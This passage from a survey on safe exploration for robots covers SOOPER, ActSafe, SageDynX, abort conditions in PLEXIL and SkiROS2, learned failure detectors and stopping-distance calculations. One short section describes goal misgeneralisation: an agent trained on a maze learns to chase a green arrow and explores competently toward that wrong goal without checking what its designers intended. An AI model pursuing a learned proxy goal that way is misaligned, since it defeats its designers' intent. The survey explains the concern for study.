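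Because step 5 ends the simulated episode at a switch, the planner learns to avoid switches when a safe alternative earns more reward. The uncertainty bonus also makes it visit places where better data could expand the set of safe policies. In simulation, the planner can try actions that the real robot would reject.

### What the SOOPER theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning:

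$$J_c(\bar\pi_n, f) \le d \quad \text{for all } n = 1,\dots,N.$$

Here $\bar\pi_n$ is the combination of exploratory and prior policies that the robot follows, and $f$ is the true dynamics. The proof relies on $Q_n$ overestimating the cost of switching to the prior policy. If the total is still below $d$ when the robot takes an exploratory action, it can make that switch at the next step and expect to finish within the budget.

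The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution and are independent from step to step.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs are smooth, with known Lipschitz constants.
- The dynamics are no more complicated than a known limit allows.
- The true dynamics are always among the plausible models, except with probability $\delta$.
- The prior policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. Its cost is also limited from every state, including states that it would never enter by itself.

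The last assumption is hard to satisfy. A prior policy that always walks slowly might have a perfect record in a simulator, but the exploratory policy could hand over control in the middle of a fast turn. The prior policy would then have to control the robot at a speed it never reaches on its own.

Like any limit on expected cost, this one permits some accidents, and the running total does little to prevent irreversible ones. A robot can become more careful as bumps add up, but its running cost from falls stays at zero until it falls. If a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, the robot relies entirely on its prediction that the probability of a fall is below 1%. The uncertainty penalty can make it cautious only in places it recognises as unfamiliar.

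Wendl and colleagues also prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes under common smoothness conditions. This is consistent with the Heaven or Hell result because SOOPER starts with a safe policy and gets a reset after every episode. They describe learning from a single run without resets as a crucial open problem.

### Results in simulation and on a small race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies under altered dynamics and then let SOOPER continue learning under the true ones. On five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each, it was the only method to stay within the cost limit on all of them. No other method that met the limit on a given task clearly outperformed it. The reported cost for each task was the largest recorded at any point in training, not just the final policy's cost. But each cost was averaged over 128 trajectories, so individual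 trajectories could still have exceeded the limit.

SOOPER also worked with camera images. In one task, it had to swing up a pole attached to a cart while keeping the cart within a permitted range, using three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels as input. It met the constraint and performed almost optimally. In another experiment, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded transitions instead of a simulator with altered dynamics, and SOOPER again improved on that policy while meeting the constraint.

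In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a physics simulator, and the car continued learning on the real track. After training, it earned roughly twice the reward of the prior policy, and its average cost over five runs stayed within the limit throughout.

This is good evidence that the method can cope with delays and noise on a real machine, but weaker evidence about rare accidents. Even five runs with no violations would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 45% per run at 95% confidence. The implementation estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, but nobody has proved that they always include the true dynamics, as Theorem 1 requires.

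### Exploring before or during the task

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same research group, separates exploration from the task. The robot begins with at least one policy known to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and follows whichever safe policy should pass through the most uncertain states. After those episodes, it looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

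According to As and colleagues, maximising reward from the start can leave the robot with a mediocre policy, because the best one may lie outside the initial safe set. They also argue that safety filters can keep a robot safe but cause it to explore arbitrarily badly. Wendl and colleagues object to the separate exploration phase because the robot may perform very poorly in that phase and collect data that the task doesn't need. SOOPER uses an uncertainty bonus to explore while doing the task.

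In theory, ActSafe adds a policy to the safe set only if it is close enough to one already there. The distance between policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\, 2C_{\max}\} + T\,C_{\max}\min\Big\{\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\sigma},\, 1\Big\}\Big],$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their actions at step $t$, $L_c$ and $L_f$ are Lipschitz constants for the cost and the dynamics, $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a step, and $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances. The pessimistic cost of the known policy plus this distance must not exceed the budget.

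The formula permits only tiny changes. In an episode of 100 steps with $C_{\max} = L_c = L_f = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1 unit of the budget left, the new policy's actions can differ from the old ones by only about 0.00001 at each step. A robot would need an enormous number of such changes to learn a new movement. As and colleagues therefore use a practical variant for more complex tasks, including control from images. They report significantly fewer constraint violations than competing methods, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee for the idealised version.

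### Learning the dynamics without resets

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more realistic case of a robot that cannot be reset, such as a household robot. In its method, SageDynX, the robot starts in a region where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. Every plan must satisfy the constraints under all plausible models and end in this region. It must also pass through an informative state under at least one plausible model.

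The robot may never reach the state it planned to reach, because it doesn't know its own dynamics exactly. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it still learns something useful. If it stays close to the planned path, it reaches a place where it had little data. If it departs from the path by more than a known amount, its model must have been inaccurate somewhere along it, and the new data can correct the model.

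The robot always has a safe way to return to the starting region, but it usually makes a new plan before it gets there. It explores only as much as the task requires, and stops when the reward it can safely guarantee is close to the highest reward that any plausible model allows.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot satisfies its constraints at every step and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. Satisfying constraints at every step is a stronger form of safety than limiting average cost. The guarantee requires a known bound on random disturbances, and the robot must be able to move between any two states in the starting region under every plausible model. To guarantee a nearly optimal policy, the robot must also know the dynamics inside that region accurately.

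Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX only in simulation, on a drone and a racing car, with ten random seeds for each. Its regret was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored before starting the task. Calculating a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, fast enough for real-time use.

Planning far ahead is difficult because small errors can grow. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant $L$, an error of $e$ at each step can add up to

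$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1})$$

after $h$ steps. With $L = 1.1$, an error of one millimetre per step can become nearly 1.2 metres after 50 steps. A robot that has to stay safe under every plausible model must leave at least that much room around a staircase, or plan over a shorter distance.

| Method | What the operator supplies | What the method guarantees with high probability | Resets during learning |
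|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | At least one safe setting | Every trial is safe. | Each trial is separate. |
| SafeMDP | Safe starting states and a map of where each move leads | Every move is safe and the robot can return. | None |
| ActSafe | At least one safe policy | Expected cost stays within the budget. | After every episode |
| SOOPER | A cautious policy that works from every state | Expected cost stays within the budget. | After every episode |
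| SageDynX | A region where the robot can stay safely and a bound on disturbances | Every state and action meets the constraints. | None |

All five also need an assumption about smoothness, and a part that buckles at 6 N could defeat any of them.

### Safe actions that stay out of reach

Caution can also permanently prevent a robot from discovering safe actions. When a robot carries a bucket of water, the water sloshes most if the robot's steps match the water's natural rhythm, so slow and fast walking might both be safe while a medium pace would spill it. A robot that starts slowly and speeds up a little at a time will stop speeding up when it nears the dangerous range, so it will never find out that fast walking is safe, however long it explores.

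Prajapat and colleagues limit their guarantee to safe policies that the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe changes to its starting policies. To discover other safe policies, the robot would have to carry out a policy that might be unsafe.

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) simulated a vehicle moving in a square area with strong random disturbances near one point. The system learned to predict the vehicle's motion, its probability of staying inside the area, and its probability of ending close enough to the start for a reset. At each iteration, the system tried the control with the most uncertain predictions, choosing only from controls for which both estimated probabilities were high enough after allowing for error.

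After 1,000 iterations, Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities of staying inside with simulated ones for a broad range of controls.

| Required probability of staying inside and of being able to reset | Mean squared error of the safety prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.701 |
| 0.7 | 0.522 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 |
| None | 0.002 |

An error of 0.701 is very large for a probability, since predicting 0.5 every time would have given an error of at most 0.25. The estimator predicts a safety probability near zero far from its data, so most of the error probably came from safe controls that it classified as unsafe. Such mistakes do no damage, but they keep the robot from using many safe actions.

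Brogat-Motte and colleagues found that exploration slowed down, and could stop altogether, where the true probabilities were close to the required ones, because the robot needed very precise estimates before it could continue. A looser requirement lets the robot explore past these places but allows more risk. An operator can sometimes avoid this trade-off with outside knowledge. For example, if a person or a simulator has established that fast walking is safe, the operator can add it as a second starting point, and the robot can explore outwards from both.

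Even when a robot can obtain precise knowledge, doing so takes many samples. Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of samples that any method needs for nearly optimal performance. For a system with six state variables and one common assumption about smoothness, halving the permitted error multiplies this limit by about 21. A robot can need fewer samples than this only by relying on stronger assumptions.

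Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics, such as encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, to future work. Household robots face similar situations when a child runs into the room or a gripper loses its hold. In these cases, the operator needs protection that doesn't depend on outcomes changing gradually.

### An agent's own reasons to explore

In all these methods, human designers write the rule that decides what to try. Some alignment researchers argue that this leaves out an important part of the problem, because a capable agent may learn to explore as a means to its own goal. Such an agent will look for information that helps it achieve that goal, but not for evidence that its designers intended a different one.

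Better exploration can make an agent more capable without correcting its goal. For example, an agent trained to reach the end of a maze, marked by a green arrow, may have learned to look for the arrow instead. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, skilful exploration will help it find the arrow sooner, but the agent has no reason to check whether its designers wanted it to go to the arrow or to the end of the maze.

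In machine learning, safe exploration usually means preventing mistakes that an engineer would regard as accidental, such as a robot driving into a wall. Critics argue that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal is a different problem, and that using one name for both causes confusion. They also point out that in ordinary training, the designers' algorithm decides how to explore from one episode to the next, so the agent's goals have no influence on that exploration. An agent that was uncertain about its goal would have a reason to seek information about the goal too.

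The reply is convincing for methods like SafeOpt and SOOPER, whose selection rules don't depend on any goal the robot has acquired. The distinction is less clear for a robot that learns continuously in a home, because the same policy may determine both how it does the work and what data it collects. A safe-exploration rule also can't correct the designers' mistakes about what counts as harm. If the cost function includes collisions but not scalds, SOOPER can keep collisions within the allowed limit while the robot experiments with boiling water.

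## Writing abort conditions into an action description

Even a cautious exploratory action needs a rule for when the robot should give up on it. Engineers can write this rule, called an abort condition, as one line of an *action description*, a machine-readable record of when an action may start, what it does, what must stay true while it runs and when it ends. The condition may be as simple as "stop if the force exceeds 5 newtons", but its effect depends on how the software handles missing readings, old measurements and lines left out of the description.

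### One push, written out in full

Suppose a robot finds an unfamiliar tin on a kitchen counter and pushes it with a fingertip to learn how heavy and slippery it is. The description might look like this:

| Part | Content | When the robot tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The tin is at least 20 cm from the edge it will move towards, and the force sensor has reported within the last 0.05 seconds. | Once, before the push |
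| Action | Move the fingertip forward at 2 cm per second, touching the tin at most 5 cm above the counter. | |
| Invariant (must hold throughout) | The force is below 5 N, the tin has moved less than 5 cm, and it tilts by less than 5 degrees. | During the push |
| Exit condition | A person has come within half a metre. | During the push |
| Time limit | 3 seconds | During the push |
| End condition | The tin has moved 3 cm. | During the push |
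| Expected effect | The tin stands upright, about 3 cm from where it was. | Once, after the push |

Each limit covers a failure that the others can miss. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a force of 5 N can slide an object of up to about 1.3 kg, so the force limit stops the push if the tin is heavier or stuck to the counter. The displacement limit stops it if the tin starts to roll. If the fingertip misses the tin, force and displacement both stay near zero, and only the time limit ends the action.

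The tilt limit is there because tall objects fall over at small forces. An object of mass $m$ and width $2b$, pushed at height $h$, begins to tip at a force of

$$F = \frac{m g b}{h}.$$

A half-kilogram bottle 7 cm wide tips at 0.86 N when pushed at a point 20 cm above the counter, so the force limit of 5 N would never trigger.

*Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024) includes a real description of this kind for a drone's take-off. The drone may start only if it is on the ground, its battery is good and it knows its position. While it climbs, the battery must not become critical. The take-off should last between one and three seconds, so finishing too early also counts as an error. The description distinguishes a failure that leaves the drone on the ground from one that leaves it in the air in an unsafe state. Software can translate a Proskill program into a formal model, prove properties of it in advance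 and then run the same model on the drone. Such proofs show that the program reacts correctly to a critical battery reading, but not that the reading is accurate.

### What PLEXIL does with a missing reading

NASA and Carnegie Mellon University jointly developed PLEXIL (2021), the Plan Execution Interchange Language. NASA has used it to control prototype rovers and drilling equipment. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of *nodes*, each of which specifies something to do and can have up to eight conditions. These include every kind in the table above except time limits, which are written as ordinary conditions that read a clock.

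In PLEXIL, every condition evaluates to True, False or Unknown. If the force sensor fails halfway through the push and the software receives Unknown instead of a number, the test "force below 5 N" also evaluates to Unknown. An invariant aborts a node only when it becomes False, so the robot keeps pushing with no working force limit. Rewriting the limit as an exit condition, "force of 5 N or more", doesn't help, because an exit condition triggers only when it becomes True.

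The engineer can fix this by writing "the force is known, and it is below 5 N". The first half becomes False when the sensor drops out, and False AND Unknown gives False, so the push stops.

Other rules have similar consequences:

| Rule in PLEXIL | Effect on a robot that loses its force sensor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition passes unless it is False. | A test that evaluates to Unknown lets the push begin. | Put the test in the start condition, which has to be True. The robot then waits. |
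| An invariant that nobody wrote counts as True. | If the engineer forgot the sensor check, the push continues and nothing reports the omission. | Require a written invariant for every physical action. |
| A failing node aborts its children without clean-up. | If the sensor check belongs to the larger task "examine the tin", its failure stops the push and also any step inside that task that would have withdrawn the finger. | Put the clean-up in a separate node beside the task, not inside it. |
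| Tests may use stale data, because the world can change while the software is still processing an earlier event. | The last good reading, perhaps 2 N, can pass the test after the real force has risen. | Test the age of the reading as well as its value. |

PLEXIL's software begins a round of checks when it is notified of an external event, such as a changed reading or a timer running out. A sensor that has stopped sending produces no events, so a test of the reading's age also needs a clock that keeps triggering checks. Engineers can set a tolerance so that the software ignores small changes, but it may then miss a dangerous one. With a tolerance of 1 N, a rise from 4.5 to 5.4 N doesn't trigger a check by itself.

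Stopping can also take longer than expected. When an invariant fails, PLEXIL sends an abort to the command and waits for an acknowledgement. If the robot has lost its connection to the arm, no acknowledgement arrives, and a clean-up step scheduled to start after the push finishes will wait too.

Tolerating Unknown can be reasonable, since a rover that aborted whenever a reading briefly dropped out might finish very few tasks. The case is weaker for an exploratory push, because the robot can easily repeat the push and the readings are its main protection.

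### Hold-conditions in SkiROS2

*SkiROS2* (Mayr, Rovida and Krueger, 2023) describes a control platform of the same name for industrial robots. Its action descriptions, called skills, have preconditions, post-conditions and *hold-conditions*, which correspond to PLEXIL's invariants. The platform tests hold-conditions at every *tick*, a signal it sends through the running program at regular intervals, so it doesn't need a sensor event to start a check.

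The tests have only two results, success and failure, but missing data is still a problem. SkiROS2 checks its conditions against a world model, in this case a database of facts about the robot and its surroundings, not a learned predictor. In the example of picking up an object, the robot must be at the object's location throughout, and the gripper must contain the object at the end. If the object slips out and no sensor or skill updates the database, the database will still list it as being in the gripper.

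The database can record events that have not happened. In a programming example from Mayr and colleagues, a mock skill waits for one second and then changes the object's recorded location from its container to the gripper, without requiring any robot to move. An engineer reviewing a hold-condition therefore has to find out what updates the fact it tests, and how often.

SkiROS2 can also test physical quantities directly. In a task where two arms insert a piston into an engine block, the skills check forces and torques and abort if these exceed their limits. Mayr and colleagues point out that a robot holding an object must put it down somewhere suitable before switching tasks, so an abort also needs a fallback policy.

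The platform can learn to push objects too. Engineers write the skill and give upper and lower limits for parameters they can't set themselves. A learning algorithm tries values within those limits, on the robot or in simulation, and an operator chooses the final settings. The robot can explore this way without being able to change its own abort conditions.

### Conditions generated from language

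Engineers can review a hand-written condition, but they can only write one for a hazard they have thought of. A model trained on text and images might suggest conditions for hazards they missed. For the tin, a language model could propose "stop if liquid appears on the counter", which the description above omits. It could also propose a precise force limit that isn't based on any measurement, so an engineer still has to check the numbers.

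Another option is to monitor the robot with a vision-language model. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor whose prompt includes the model's role, the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and requires an analysis of how the robot and relevant objects move before a verdict. Running a large model continuously is slow and takes a lot of computation. *RAFAIL* (2026) therefore uses one only beforehand, to mark which relationships between objects matter at each stage of successful demonstrations. A separate detector then monitors those relationships while the robot works.

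A sentence that describes danger may not work well as an alarm. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare views of a simulated race car with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They found no rise in the score in the 1 to 40 steps before each collision.

They also used CLIP scores in training. In the hardest of three driving settings, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the easiest it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. The score for danger had almost no influence on training, so it can't explain the improvement in the hardest setting. Some of that improvement may have come from cars that did less, since 28.6% of the episodes there had no collision cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% under ordinary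 training. An operator who saw only the lower accident rate could have concluded that the model was anticipating crashes.

### Early learned triggers

*Leave no Trace* introduced an abort condition that a robot learns while it practises. The robot trains one policy to do the task and another to return to the start. Before each action $a$ in state $s$, it estimates the value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ that the return policy could still achieve afterwards. If

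$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min},$$

the robot doesn't take the action, and the return policy takes over. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of getting back.

A simulated pushing arm eventually achieved the same reward as with ordinary training while needing half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many. On a small grid, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%. But the robot still had to learn from visits to dangerous states. The method also treats all resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach.

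Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, instead learn an emergency stop from an expert's behaviour. They estimate how often the expert visits each state and remove the least visited states, up to a total visit probability of $\xi$. An episode ends whenever the learner enters a removed state. If the probabilities are exact and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best remaining policy earns at most $\xi H$ less than the expert over $H$ steps. With $\xi = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the loss is at most 10.

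The guarantee weakens when the probabilities must be estimated. For 100 states and an extra error of 0.1 in $\xi$, the formula requires about 3.8 million demonstrations for 95% confidence, although ten were enough on one simulated grid.

Ainsworth and colleagues succeeded in speeding up learning, which was their aim, but their bound is on lost reward, not damage, and each stop was a simulator reset. The method would also be awkward for exploration, because a stop based on the expert's states could end every attempt to push the tin if the expert never handled it.

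### Failure detectors for robot policies

Recent detectors monitor large learned policies and raise an alarm when a run seems likely to fail. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on both successful and failed runs to recognise failure from the internal activity of a vision-language-action policy. It then uses a method called conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold for each moment, based on successful runs alone. The failure score of a new successful run should stay below this threshold throughout with probability $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, at most one successful run in ten should cause a false alarm.

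This guarantee places no limit on missed failures. It also assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, and runs of an exploratory action may not. *SAFE* ranked a random failed run above a random successful one about 82% of the time on tasks it had trained on and about 78% of the time on new tasks.

Collecting data on failures can be dangerous. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues therefore train a detector only on successes and treat unfamiliar observations as a sign of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which also needs no failure data, combines a measure of unfamiliarity with a test of whether the policy's successive plans agree. An unfamiliar tin could set off either detector before anything had gone wrong.

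An alarm also has to come early enough. *FailureSpot* (2026) criticises *SAFE* for labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure, which can make the detected start of the failure too early or too late, and labels individual moments instead. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run. This change moved its image-based detector's average alarm from 95% to 45% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%.

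ReAP combines that detector with a predictor, which estimates how risky the scene will look after the policy's next few actions. Either can raise the alarm. Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with eight earlier detectors on simulated household tasks, using two policies, OpenVLA and π0. The table includes Xu and colleagues' detector, *SAFE*, along with FIPER, which combines the unfamiliarity of observations with uncertainty about actions, and Diff-DAgger, which uses action uncertainty alone. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published detection counts and balanced accuracy.

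| Detector | Policy | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Average alarm time, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 30% | 24% | 7% after failure began |
| *SAFE* | OpenVLA | 49% | 11% | 5% after |
| FIPER | OpenVLA | 68% | 7% | 49% after |
| ReAP | OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 8% before |
| Xu and colleagues | π0 | 84% | 12% | 10% after |
| *SAFE* | π0 | 84% | 11% | 2% after |
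| FIPER | π0 | 85% | 12% | 18% after |
| Diff-DAgger | π0 | 99% | 93% | 12% before |
| ReAP | π0 | 78% | 5% | 5% before |

Diff-DAgger caught nearly every failure because it raised an alarm on nearly every run. ReAP offered the best compromise, but it still missed about a fifth of the failures. Its average warning time covers only the failures it caught, and another AI model estimated when each failure began. Some alarms may well have come too late.

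False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If one run in a hundred fails, ReAP's rates for OpenVLA mean that only about 3% of its alarms are genuine. An operator who gets that many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms.

The average of ReAP's accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs was 68% on three new tasks and 77% on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds for the new tasks using successful runs of those tasks, which a robot trying a task for the first time doesn't have. They also tested ReAP on a real robot with cloth, plates and cubes, but they only recorded the alarms, so the experiment doesn't show whether stopping the robot would have helped.

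Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, let a monitor interrupt a real robot. A hand-written rule activates the monitor half a second before the gripper is due to close. A learned model then predicts how the scene will look half a second after the gripper closes, and the robot aborts if the predicted scene looks like a failed grasp. To check whether each abort was right, the researchers had the robot pause for five seconds and then continue.

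| Object | Failed grasps caught | Successful grasps aborted |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The calculation takes about 22 milliseconds, so the warning arrives in time to keep the gripper open. But the monitor needed roughly 250 labelled grasps for each task, and its scores are not reliable probabilities. The abort threshold was a "failure probability" of 0.61 for the towel and 0.02 for the box. An engineer who used the towel's threshold for a new object could miss most of the failures. Zheng and colleagues leave recovery after an abort to future work.

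In most of these experiments, "failure" means the robot didn't complete its task. A harmless missed grasp counts as a failure, but a run in which the robot knocks over a glass may count as a success if it completes the task. A high detection rate is therefore only indirect evidence that a detector would prevent damage.

### Learning when an action may start

A robot can also learn preconditions from records of successful actions. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, do this conservatively. They begin by assuming that every possible fact is required, including contradictory ones such as "the counter is dry" and "the counter is not dry". Whenever the action succeeds, they remove the facts that were false at the time. If $S_a$ is the set of states in which action $a$ has succeeded, the learned precondition is

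$$\text{pre}(a) = \bigcap_{s \in S_a} \{\text{facts true in } s\}.$$

Suppose a robot has successfully pushed a full tin and an empty tin, both on a dry counter. The learner drops the requirement about the tin's contents but keeps the requirement that the counter be dry, even if a wet one would be safe. It never removes a real requirement, because a real requirement is true in every success. The learned requirements may therefore be stricter than necessary but never too loose, provided that the vocabulary includes every fact that matters, the records are accurate and the action always has the same effect in the same state.

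Mordoch, Juba and Stern (2023) later extended the method to numbers in *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models*. Their rule allows an action only when its measurements lie inside the smallest convex region containing the past successes. If a robot has safely pushed a light short tin, a heavy short tin and a light tall tin, it still may not push a heavy tall one. The rule is safe if the true precondition is a set of linear limits. It fails for the bucket that spills only at a medium walking pace, because that pace lies between two safe ones.

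*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) deals with records in which some facts are missing. Its method keeps a precondition unless a record shows that the action succeeded while the precondition was false. Missing data therefore make the robot more cautious, whereas in PLEXIL the robot can go ahead when a precondition is Unknown.

None of these methods allows an action to be tried for the first time. Until a success is recorded, all the contradictory requirements remain, so no state can satisfy them. The conditions for the first trial have to come from an engineer, a simulator or another robot.

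### A checklist for reviewing an abort condition

1. Name the harm that the condition should prevent, and the measurement that should change before it happens. A correct trigger may still come too late to limit the risk.
2. Disconnect the sensor during a harmless test, then freeze it at a normal value. The action should stop both times.
3. Add up the delays from the physical event to the end of the motion. At 2 cm per second, a delay of 0.15 seconds moves the fingertip another 3 mm.
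4. List every condition that the description leaves blank and look up its default value.
5. Trace what happens to each running step after an abort, including when the arm doesn't acknowledge it. Check that the clean-up and fallback can still run.
6. For a condition written by a language model, find a measurement or calculation that supports each number.
7. For a learned condition, ask which objects and tasks supplied the data, whether "failure" meant harm or only an unfinished task, and how many failures it missed.
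8. Record every alarm, and every accident that happened without one. A condition that has never triggered may be unnecessary, or it may not work.

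## Whether an abort condition bounds the risk

An abort condition can bound the risk of an action with an unknown outcome only if the operator already knows something about that outcome. For example, if the operator has established that an untried action has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in ruin, good abort conditions can make that chance several times smaller. An operator who has no idea what might go wrong can't get a reliable bound from abort conditions.

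This is because an abort prevents an unrecoverable outcome only if four requirements all hold:

1. Coverage: at least one condition in the action description responds to the harm that the action is heading for.
2. Detection: the robot's sensors show that the condition has been met.
3. Timing: the robot stops before the damage happens.
4. Safe stop: the robot can recover from the state it is in after stopping.

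Engineers can check all four for a familiar action. When the outcome is unknown, any of them can fail without warning.

### How each requirement can fail

Suppose a household robot turns an unfamiliar knob on a cooker to find out what it does. Its action description has abort conditions that limit the force and the angle. The knob turns easily, and unlit gas flows into the kitchen. The robot doesn't abort, because both readings stay within their limits. The conditions work as the engineer intended, but none of them covers gas.

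An engineer who thinks of gas can add the condition "stop if there is gas in the air". The abort conditions then cover gas, but a robot with only cameras and force sensors can't detect it, because the kitchen looks the same with or without gas. Disconnecting the sensors one by one in a test wouldn't reveal the problem, because no sensor is faulty.

Now suppose the robot presses an unfamiliar light switch in the same kitchen, and a spark from the switch ignites the gas. Even an instant stop would come too late, because every reading is normal until the spark. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which tests an exploration method on a simulated ground robot, includes a similar hazard, landmines, and counts their detonation as irrecoverable, along with tipping over and getting stuck. The robot may have a moment to react as it tips over, but not once it has set off a landmine. As in Heaven or Hell,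 the damage is done before the robot can respond, so a precondition might prevent this kind of accident but an abort condition can't.

A robot can also stop in time and still be in a dangerous position. Suppose it is pulling a box out of a pile in the cellar, with an instruction to stop if the pile shifts. The camera shows the pile shifting, and the arm stops at once. But the box was holding up the pile, which now leans on the arm. The pile will fall whether the robot continues or lets go.

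### Stopping before a stair edge

Timing is the easiest requirement to calculate. A robot moving at speed $v$ covers some distance before its brakes act and some more while it slows down. With a reaction time $\tau$ and a braking deceleration $a$, its stopping distance is

$$x = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.30 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, or 0.55 metres in total. An abort condition that triggers 0.60 metres from a stair edge therefore stops the robot 5 centimetres before the edge.

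Now suppose the floor is wet, the robot hasn't detected this, and its braking deceleration falls to 0.5 m/s². The robot needs 1.30 metres to stop. The condition triggers in the right place and the brakes act on time, but the robot goes over the edge at about 0.84 m/s.

The operator could prevent this by limiting the speed. Setting the stopping distance to 0.55 metres with the weaker braking gives

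$$0.3v + v^2 = 0.55,$$

so $v$ is about 0.6 m/s. The stop is reliable again, but only if braking never falls below 0.5 m/s², and the robot had yet to learn how well it could brake on this floor. If there is soap in the water and braking falls to 0.3 m/s², a robot moving at 0.6 m/s needs 0.78 metres and goes over the edge after all.

Going even slower makes the stop less sensitive to such errors. The table gives the stopping distance in metres for the same reaction time.

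| Speed | Braking of 2 m/s² | Braking of 0.5 m/s² | Braking of 0.1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.55 | 1.30 | 5.30 |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.98 |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

At 1 m/s, an abort trigger at 0.60 metres is sufficient only if the robot can brake at 1.67 m/s² or more. At 0.1 m/s, the robot needs to brake at only about 0.009 m/s², and an operator who knows very little about the floor can still be fairly confident that it can.

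Cars have the same problem on a larger scale. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines a set of driving rules that uses Newtonian mechanics to prove that a car is following at a safe distance. The calculation depends on friction, slope and the condition of the brakes. When two cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the one in front can brake at up to 1 g, the acceleration of gravity, the car behind needs a gap of about 17 metres if it can brake equally hard. If ice limits its braking to 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres.

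Assuming the worst everywhere is impractical because it would require a gap of 695 metres even on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into narrow classes, such as icy hills and flat dry roads, and proving a safe distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right class. This is easier to manage, but a car that mistakes ice for dry road will still follow at a distance that is safe only on dry road.

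Slopes affect stopping distance indoors too. If grip limits the robot's braking to 2 m/s² on a level floor, a 5-degree downward slope reduces it to about 1.1 m/s². The stopping distance from 1 m/s then rises to 0.74 metres, which is enough to send the robot over the edge on a dry floor.

A robot can learn about its braking before it goes near the stairs. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could occasionally brake to check that its brakes still work as expected. A household robot could run this check at 0.3 m/s in the middle of a room, where it would stop in less than 20 centimetres even on the wet floor. But the test only shows how well the robot stops on that part of the floor, and there may be a puddle at the top of the stairs. The brakes can also change. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026)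 describes tests of a car brake in which friction varied substantially with temperature, wear-in and contamination, even though the disk and pad stayed the same.

The operator can also have the wrong kind of model, which is worse than a wrong number in the right model. *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-wheeled self-balancing board that brakes by shifting a weight. Because the weight moves slowly, the paper's model predicts a stopping distance of 0.53 metres from 0.35 m/s. A simpler model, in which a constant braking force acts at once, predicts 0.13 metres.

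Their controller brakes whenever the predicted braking path would leave the safe area. They tested it only in simulation:

- When the board behaved as the controller's models assumed, it broke a safety limit in 1.8% of 500 missions.
- When certain parameters lay outside the range that the controller allowed for, it did so in 6% to 12% of missions.
- When shifting the weight changed the board's acceleration, instead of setting its speed as the model assumed, it did so in at least 99%.

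All these tests used the same rule for when to brake. Harwani and colleagues assumed the form of the braking response without measuring it, and they call this the most safety-critical open question in their work.

### Calculating the residual risk

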